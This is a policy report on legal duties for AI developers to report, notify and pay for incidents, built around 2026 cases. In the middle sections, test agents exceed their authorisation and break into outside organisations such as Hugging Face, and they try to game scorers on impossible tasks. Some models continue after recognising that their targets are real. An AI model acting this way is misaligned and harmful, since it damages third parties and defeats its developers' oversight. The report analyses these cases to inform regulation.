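# Common duties for AI developers: incident reporting, notification and liability for internal testing, and how far they reach into entrepreneurial companies

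## How models are tested inside AI companies, and what went wrong in 2026

Common duties for AI developers are legal obligations that are identical for every developer above a legal threshold of computing power, revenue or both. Companies above the threshold are usually called frontier developers because they train the most capable general-purpose models. The subject became urgent in 2026, after models being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, broke into the computer systems of organisations outside the tests.

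This report covers three duties. A duty to report requires a developer to tell a government about an incident. A duty to notify requires it to tell the outsiders whose systems or data its model reached. A duty to pay makes it liable for harm its model caused, including harm from before the model's release. An incident is an event in which a model caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Each law has its own definition, however, and much depends on the wording.

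The main objection is that a statute can set only broad limits for companies where staff start projects on their own initiative, decisions are spread out and speed is rewarded. Most of the choices that create or reduce risk fall well within those limits. On this view, the shared habits of the people in the company matter more than the statute.

### From training to release

A model usually goes through training, internal evaluation and internal deployment before the public can use it. The developer first trains the model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. Then, in a process called reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it to make what scored well more likely. Much of this work now involves AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

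In internal evaluation, the developer or its contractor gives the model a set of tasks to find out what it can do. Unlike in training, the scores are not used to update the model. In internal deployment, the company uses the model for its own work, such as writing software, often before anyone outside has access. These stages overlap a fair amount, since companies evaluate unfinished versions of a model while training continues. Companies also use some models only for research and never release them to the public.

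The protections around a model also differ by stage. A finished product has several layers of safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and standing instructions to stay within bounds. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that training and evaluation workloads often run without these layers. Developers deliberately leave them out when testing hacking ability, because a filter that blocks hacking would also hide how well the model can hack. They need to know that to decide which safeguards the released product should have.

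Developers give such a model tools and a network connection because an agent without tools can do almost nothing, so testing one would measure almost nothing. OpenAI's research environment gave agents a usable computer, with a command line, a programming language, a browser and a way to install software, and controlled network access separately. Some tasks ran with no internet access, others with limited browsing or software downloads. The downloads went through an internal service between the agents and the public internet. Agents needed credentials to use this service, and OpenAI issued the same credential to many of them.

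In a typical cybersecurity test, the agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof of success. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the test scenarios contain realistic details on purpose, to show how a model would perform against real systems, and that outside partners build some of them because they can offer more variety than Anthropic could alone. With tests this realistic, safety depends almost entirely on containment. If containment fails, a capable hacking agent gets out with its usual restraints reduced and an instruction to break into something.

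### The attack on Hugging Face

This happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The victim, Hugging Face, runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a piece of software.

On 27 June, before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out the internal download service, and the next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter settings and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings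 that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

The fullest outside account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent group, after six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the new experiments and intended each to work in isolation. From 8 July about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through the download service, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents reached the public internet. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' working login credentials exposed online and passed them to the rest.

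The attack itself ran from 11 to 13 July and involved about 700 agents. METR examined 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. In their logged reasoning, the agents often described the activity as outside their assignment, but they went ahead anyway. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. METR could not establish why, so there is no good basis for crediting anyone's intervention. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

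According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes behind Hugging Face's dataset service, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private material that users had placed on Hugging Face. They took over a testing application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider, but did not compromise Modal's own platform. They stored files in an account belonging to a user of another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. After a single intrusion like this, a developer might owe notice to several kinds of outsiders: the platform, its users, and people whose accounts were used only to carry out the intrusion.

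Hugging Face went public first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, was still checking whether the attacker had reached partner or customer data, and had reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, and wrongly guessed that it was either a commercial model whose restrictions had been bypassed or a freely downloadable model with none.

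On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the intruders. On 19 July a separate alert led responders to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The next day, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in the Organization 1 account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the likely link that day and informed the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had detected, investigated and announced the intrusion itself, but it did not learn whose agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended.

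In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it also sells, and to "an even more capable pre-release model". An update a week later corrected the impression this gave by explaining that the second model was a research prototype OpenAI had never meant to release. It also disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. None of this suggests bad faith, but it shows how much a company can get wrong or leave out when it writes its first report a day after discovery. Anyone drafting a reporting deadline has to account for this.

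Detailed accounts came out on 26 August, with 37 pages from OpenAI and 91 from METR and Redwood (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Both give the same main cause, a test containing tasks that nobody could do. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model despite many attempts, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. Agents with an impossible task and a large budget kept looking for other ways to get a passing score.

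The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were searching for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, also says they were trying to steal the solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR is probably more reliable on this point, because it had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face could infer the purpose only from the actions it recovered. But the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading. METR warns that this may have biased its understanding of events.

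### Evaluation or training run

The agents in the July attack were being evaluated, not trained, although accounts of the case differ. OpenAI's technical report places the attack in ExploitGym evaluation runs, and METR found that the vast majority of the agents involved, and possibly all, had started on ExploitGym tasks.

The July attack happened during an evaluation, but part of its cause lies in training. In May, several agents in training received tasks that depended on files they could not reach. One left a note on the internal download service asking whether any other agent had the file. Others found such notes and added their own, and these notes grew into a first message board. The research model that drove most of the July attack went through training while that board existed. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that, during one of that model's training runs, agents tried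 more and more often to probe their surroundings for unintended tools. Some of these attempts succeeded and earned reward, which reinforces the behaviour.

METR worked from transcripts and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. It tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Many of the transcripts lacked small parts, so METR estimates that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' board activity. This was a real check, but OpenAI supplied all the data, chose the dates in scope (26 June to 13 July) and had the right to redact non-public information. The May training runs fell outside those dates, so OpenAI's account is the only source for them.

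The stage at which an incident occurs matters because a legal duty can cover one stage but not another. A statute requiring developers to report incidents that occur during testing would cover the July attack. It might well not cover the incident of 13 May, when an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for a file on the platform. The harm was slight, but the user was a real person outside the company, and the agent was not authorised to use the token.

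A duty that begins at release would miss both events. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the research model, which OpenAI did not plan to release. It is harder to say whether that model was deployed internally, meaning that the company used it for its own work. OpenAI says that a small number of its staff used the model for internal research, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that counts. The public record does not settle the question, because OpenAI redacted some of the context on how the model was trained and used. If legislators want to cover events like these, it seems more robust to define the duty by what a model did to outsiders, regardless of whether the model had been released or deployed internally.

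### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its past cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet, a total of 141,006 runs. The review began on 23 July, and that day Anthropic found worrying transcripts and halted its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a model had gained unauthorised access to a different organisation's systems. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

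Anthropic had hired a contractor, Irregular, to provide the test environments in these cases, and the two companies misunderstood each other about network access. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open, so no model had to get past a barrier. When a model came across real systems, it mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. The test used an invented company whose name matched a real company's web address, and in four runs the model broke into the real company's systems. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the target as real in its logged reasoning, but this never led it to stop.

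In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 internet addresses and systems for a substitute target and compromised one company's application. It stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real.

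The figure of three organisations depends on who counts as affected. Anthropic's account of the malicious package describes the effects on the security company but does not identify the owner or owners of the other 14 systems on which the package ran. A developer that decides alone whether such owners count has some reason to define "affected" narrowly.

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had detected anything. They learned of the intrusion from Anthropic, which had looked because OpenAI had disclosed something similar. Without OpenAI's announcement, the April breach might have stayed unknown for much longer.

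Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures in how its models behave, because the models had received false information about their situation. It also noted that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but cautioned that three uncontrolled cases prove little. In September, CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reported findings that weaken Anthropic's initial view. The company's continuing investigation had found two recurring problems in the models themselves: a tendency to discount evidence that they were on the live internet, and a willingness to take potentially harmful actions for the sake of the task.

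The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had overlooked a set of test sessions in its July review, found them in August and disclosed the case on 9 September. The earliest known breach therefore dates from January rather than April, and the company did not know of it for about seven months. Anthropic said that it had notified everyone affected and gave few further details. Its preliminary view was that the case was no more severe than the other three. It has since engaged METR to investigate, for an initial eight weeks according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The terms give METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and are broader than those it had at OpenAI.

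These cases are the best documented, but they are probably not the only ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR had already recorded dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log such events systematically. In early September, Reuters revealed, as CNA also reports, that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and several other websites. OpenAI had known about this and chosen not to disclose it.

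## The case for the same duties on every developer

OpenAI may have benefited from staying silent about the German-language wiki, but its silence didn't help the site's owners or other developers whose agents might have been doing the same thing. The case for common duties rests on this conflict between one company's interests and everyone else's.

A developer's internal test can harm people who never agreed to the risk. A customer who buys access to a model signs a contract and can take its business elsewhere, but Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its July evaluations, nor did the companies that Anthropic's models broke into have a say in that testing. Economists call this an externality: the developer benefits from a faster or more realistic test, while someone else bears part of the harm. A company that counts only its own losses will take too little care. On this argument, every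 developer should also have the same duty, because outsiders cannot choose whose agents reach their servers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants to apply the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" to AI companies, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

Developers can also learn from each other's incidents. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue that developers could revise their safety policies and emergency plans in light of each other's failures. They point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harm from deployed systems and leaves out near misses. The best example came two years later, when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records and find break-ins it had missed. This is only one example, but Anthropic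 needed very little information to act. It had to know only that such a thing could happen, and did not need OpenAI's code or transcripts.

The remaining argument concerns the risk of disclosing incidents before competitors do. A company that discloses an incident risks its reputation and may expose itself to lawsuits or give away commercial secrets. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to hold back unless they have some assurance that their competitors will take the same risks.

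### Why neither company discloses

A small game with invented numbers shows how this works. Two companies have each had an incident that nobody outside knows about. A company that discloses its incident loses 4 through bad press, legal trouble and customers who leave. Every disclosure also gives each company lessons worth 3, because outside experts examine the incident and both companies can use what they find. Each cell in the table gives the first company's result, then its rival's.

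| | Rival discloses | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Company discloses** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Company stays silent** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the rival discloses, the company gets 3 by staying silent and only 2 by disclosing. If the rival stays silent, the company gets 0 by also staying silent and loses 1 by disclosing. Silence is better by 1 in both cases. The rival faces the same choice, so neither discloses and both end up with 0, although each would have had 2 if both had disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when both companies are careful and honest. It arises whenever a company loses more by disclosing than the lessons are worth to it (4 against 3), but less than they are worth to both companies together (6).

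A penalty of more than 1 for staying silent makes disclosure the better choice for a company, whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 2, silence brings the company 1 if the rival discloses and −2 if the rival does not, while disclosure still brings 2 or −1. Both companies then disclose, neither pays the penalty, and each is 2 better off than without the law.

A company is penalized for concealing an incident only if someone finds out. If the chance of that is one in four, the penalty has to be more than four times what the company saves by concealing the incident, and if it is one in ten, more than ten times. The chance may well be low, since at least two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing. Anthropic was also slow to find the break-ins, and no company can disclose what it has not found. A penalty for concealment could also discourage a company from looking too hard for incidents,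 so a duty to report probably needs to come with a duty to monitor.

Lawmakers could also make disclosure cheaper. If it cost 2 rather than 4, a company would gain by disclosing whatever its rival did. Kolt and colleagues suggest two measures that would lower the cost: reports that hide the developer's identity from competitors, and safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal claims if it reports properly.

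They also propose reciprocity, so that only developers that contribute reports receive other developers' reports. In the game, a silent company would then get 0 instead of 3 when its rival disclosed, so each company would do better to disclose if the other did. But a company would still do better to stay silent if its rival was silent, so neither would want to go first. To address this, Kolt and colleagues propose that developers pay a bond in advance and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. A bond of more than 1 would have the same effect as the penalty.

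The game's weak assumption is that a company learns the lessons of its own incident only by disclosing it. If it could learn just as much in private, two silent companies would have 3 each, while two that disclosed would still have 2. Both would then prefer that everyone kept quiet, and the case for a duty would have to rest on the benefit to outsiders, which the table leaves out. A company can probably learn some of the lessons in private, but not all of them. METR and OpenAI came to different conclusions about what the July agents were looking for, which suggests that outside scrutiny can find things a company misses.

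### Promises in place of law

Two examples from 2026 give little support to the idea that fear of damaging its reputation could hold a company to a voluntary commitment as effectively as a penalty would.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023, contains the rules the company set for itself to match its safeguards to what its models can do. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

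The incentives around pausing are much like those around disclosing. A company that pauses alone takes all the losses while its rivals carry on. The new condition amounts to a promise to hold back only when the company would lose little by doing so. Anthropic did change the policy openly, and it halted its cyber evaluations in July on its own decision. Companies can evidently stop for a while when they have just found something alarming, but promising years ahead to stop for as long as necessary is much harder.

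The White House accord of 29 September 2026 involves more companies, so in principle it could solve the problem of going first. President Trump signed the one-page document with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Leading figures from Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord describes four layers of control:

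- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It also does not set a common auditor or testing method, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies are to work out standards among themselves. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US committee on foreign investment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he applies that committee's standard that an agreement must be effective,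 verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He observes that the signatories write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, wording that nobody could later prove a company had violated. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards.

The companies' commitments have since become less vague. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. Outsiders can now check whether the companies meet some of these deadlines, but the White House statement, as CNA reports it, includes no consequence for missing one.

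None of the accord's four layers requires a company to report an incident to a government, tell the outsiders affected or pay for the damage. A company could therefore honour the whole accord and still keep an incident like the wiki takeover to itself. This is a larger limitation, but it has drawn less comment.

The accord also leaves each company in control of what its auditor hears. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), recounts that OpenAI fired three safety researchers two days after the signing. One of them had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers dispute this, and the public evidence does not settle who is right. Koch and his co-authors also complain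 that OpenAI disclosed the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. That is accurate but a little unfair, since OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own, and the wiki is a much better example for their argument.

### Who writes the rules

If promises are too weak and a law is needed, the companies will want to help write it. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often so that they burden newcomers more than established firms. Hawley suspects the AI companies of this. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he attacked proposals that he said would exempt them from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to limit competition. MeriTalk quotes him as saying: "No to the antitrust exemption. No to them writing the regulations." Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions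 antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and warns that the regular meetings promised in the accord may raise similar concerns.

OpenAI gave more grounds for the suspicion on 9 September 2026, when it asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before adjourning in December. It wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting for the most advanced systems. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that the company also endorsed four California bills and promised to support state legislation until Congress acted. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, also lists evaluation gates before deployment among the company's requests. This was a considerable change, because OpenAI had long resisted regulation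 and had lobbied against some of the California bills. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company acknowledged it had declined to endorse some of these measures in the past.

NDTV also reports that critics close to the White House said the companies were instead lobbying for rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) reports that OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm a16z back super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit, which campaign for a national framework that would override state rules. Yet OpenAI has asked California to toughen a law it once fought, and its top political strategist, Chris Lehane, calls the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism". Stan thinks these positions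 are consistent if OpenAI cares more about who drafts the rules than about where they come from.

This reading is plausible, but it does not show that the rules would be bad, because they could serve both the company's interest and the public's. In the disclosure game, a company that expects to have to disclose anyway gains when the law makes its rival disclose too, because its result rises from −1 to 2. OpenAI was in roughly that position in September, after a summer of damaging revelations.

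A company's influence could do the most damage in how the duties are worded. In a separate post that summer, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation, which would reach well beyond released products. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's description of serious incidents as ones that could "bypass a third party's security controls and compromise the third party's confidential information". Because of the "and", agents that turn somebody's public website into a message board might not count. OpenAI's September list, as the news agencies reported it, includes incident reporting but neither notice to outsiders nor liability.

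Hawley mainly objects to who drafts the rules, and he wants binding ones. He has outlined a bill that would make companies liable for agents they design recklessly. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, are also pressing for a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

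The risk of capture is probably greater without a law. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Tom Wheeler, Brookings Institution, 2026) argues that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A duty to report to a government also eases the antitrust problem, because officials can pass on the lessons and rivals have less need to meet. Kolt and colleagues propose that only the government receive details of how a model was built, and that other developers receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards. They admit that the two kinds of information overlap, because a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable.

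### Small developers and thresholds

A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a team to detect, document and report incidents costs 2 million dollars a year. That is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of 500 million dollars, and 20 per cent for one with sales of 10 million. A law that imposed the same duties on both could push the smaller one out of the market without making anyone much safer.

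Legislators address the burden on start-ups with thresholds. Utah's HB 286, which failed this year, would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (the basic calculations performed in training). Its heaviest duties would have fallen on those earning at least 500 million dollars a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, uses the same computing threshold and would scale its audits to a company's revenue and resources, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains. Few companies would meet either test, so most start-ups would have no duties under these bills.

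Harm to outsiders does not depend on the developer's sales. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published would have done the same damage if a company with ten employees had been running the test. A revenue threshold exempts a well-funded young company that has a very capable model but few customers. A computing threshold misses capable models that were trained with fewer operations because of better methods. It also misses companies that don't train models. A start-up can buy access to someone else's model, turn it into a hacking agent and test it carelessly, and a contractor such as Irregular can set up a test with a live internet connection.

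OpenAI would rather base the rules on what models can do than on company size. It would also limit them to the few companies that build the most powerful models and place no new restrictions on openly released models. Capability is closer to the danger than revenue is, though it is much harder to measure. A company can estimate its computing use before training and read its revenue from its accounts, but it has to test a model to learn what it can do. The incidents of 2026 happened during tests, so a duty that began only once the results were in would come too late.

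A more promising answer is to set different thresholds for different duties. A high threshold makes sense for annual audits, which cost money whether or not anything goes wrong. A duty to tell outsiders that a developer's agent was in their system costs very little until that happens, so there is little reason to exempt small companies. Reporting falls in between, because a useful report requires good logs and someone to read them. Companies below a reporting threshold would also learn from other companies' reports without contributing their own, unless lawmakers adopted something like the reciprocity rule.

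### One national rule or many

American states have moved faster than Congress on AI, and their laws differ. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that states could adopt different definitions of AI products and that inconsistent requirements would be especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is not much of a guide to what a few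 reporting duties for the largest developers would cost.

The argument from the disclosure game requires only that every rival face a similar duty. One large state can bring that about without a national law if its own law covers every developer that does business there. Differing state laws do, however, take time and attention when a company can least spare them. In the first hours after a breach, it may have to work out which of several definitions of an incident applies and which form goes to which office.

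The federal remedy is preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties for AI developers on openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that other rules would survive, including general laws and protections for minors. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposes broad preemption. He told the Washington panel, which was discussing a proposed three-year bar on state laws, that "three years is a lifetime in AI." His bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

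Since then the balance has shifted towards the states. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override state laws only where they are less protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. A floor protects outsiders better than a ceiling would, but it leaves Schruers's complaint about conflicting definitions largely unanswered. Congress could meet part of that complaint by setting a single national definition of an incident and a single reporting form, while letting states demand more.

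None of this is likely to become law soon. Fiefia told the December panel that he was not confident of a comprehensive federal law within twelve months, even though Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC and wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, did not expect one within a year either.

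## Reporting incidents to a government

Developers have no general duty under US federal law to tell a government about dangerous behaviour they discover in testing. A CNA explainer dated 16 September 2026 lists existing rules that an AI incident might trigger. For example, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A company that finds something alarming in a test may not have to report it to anyone if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

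California and the European Union already have reporting duties specifically for AI developers, and New York will have one from 1 January 2027. Several bills in Congress would create a federal duty. The basic pattern is the same everywhere. When a developer learns of an event that fits a legal definition, it must report the event to a government office within a set time. The office keeps most of the report confidential and may pass it to other agencies. A developer that fails to report can be fined. The definition matters most because developers face no deadline or fine for events outside it.

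### The main laws and bills

California's duty to report incidents comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). New York's comes from the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments aligned RAISE more closely with SB 53 (Gluck, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, 2026), but some differences remain. The largest difference in incident reporting is the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026) and 15 days in California. RAISE's definitions and penalties are in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*.

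In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice for these models sets fixed deadlines for doing so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the Act, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out.

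Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the federal bill in the table, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). In his press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, Moran argues that the country has no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. The latest step listed on LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page is the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

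| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code (EU) | Moran bill (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In committee |
| **Who must report** | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations | Same threshold, for models with a link to New York | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates |
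| **Event** | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | "Serious incident" | "Reportable activity", including some capabilities and near misses |
| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 7 days; sooner for imminent or ongoing serious harm |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office | Secretary of Commerce |
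| **Contents** | Date, reason the event qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same | Harm, chain of events, the model's part, response | Description, date of discovery, causes including safeguard failures, security implications |
| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Officials bound to secrecy | Exempt from public-records law, with limits on use against the developer |
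| **Follow-up** | Corrections optional | Corrections optional | Updates and a final report | Updates compulsory |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2 million for each day |

The New York and California laws also differ in geographic reach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that RAISE covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such express limit, so it may apply to developers based outside California.

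There are also two rival federal bills. The FRONTIER Act, which would override some state law, went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. Moran also sponsors the second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that it would combine incident reports with a power for the Department of Homeland Security to order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models.

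### What counts as an incident

SB 53 and RAISE define a critical safety incident in the same words. It is any one of these events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

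A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

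These thresholds are very high. A model could escape from a test, break into a hospital's computers and copy every patient record without meeting any of the first three descriptions, if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion. Only the clause on deception can apply without harm, and it excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, keeps the structure of this list but drops the injury requirement from the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. This change of only a few words would bring many more events within the duty. The duty's scope would also depend heavily on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

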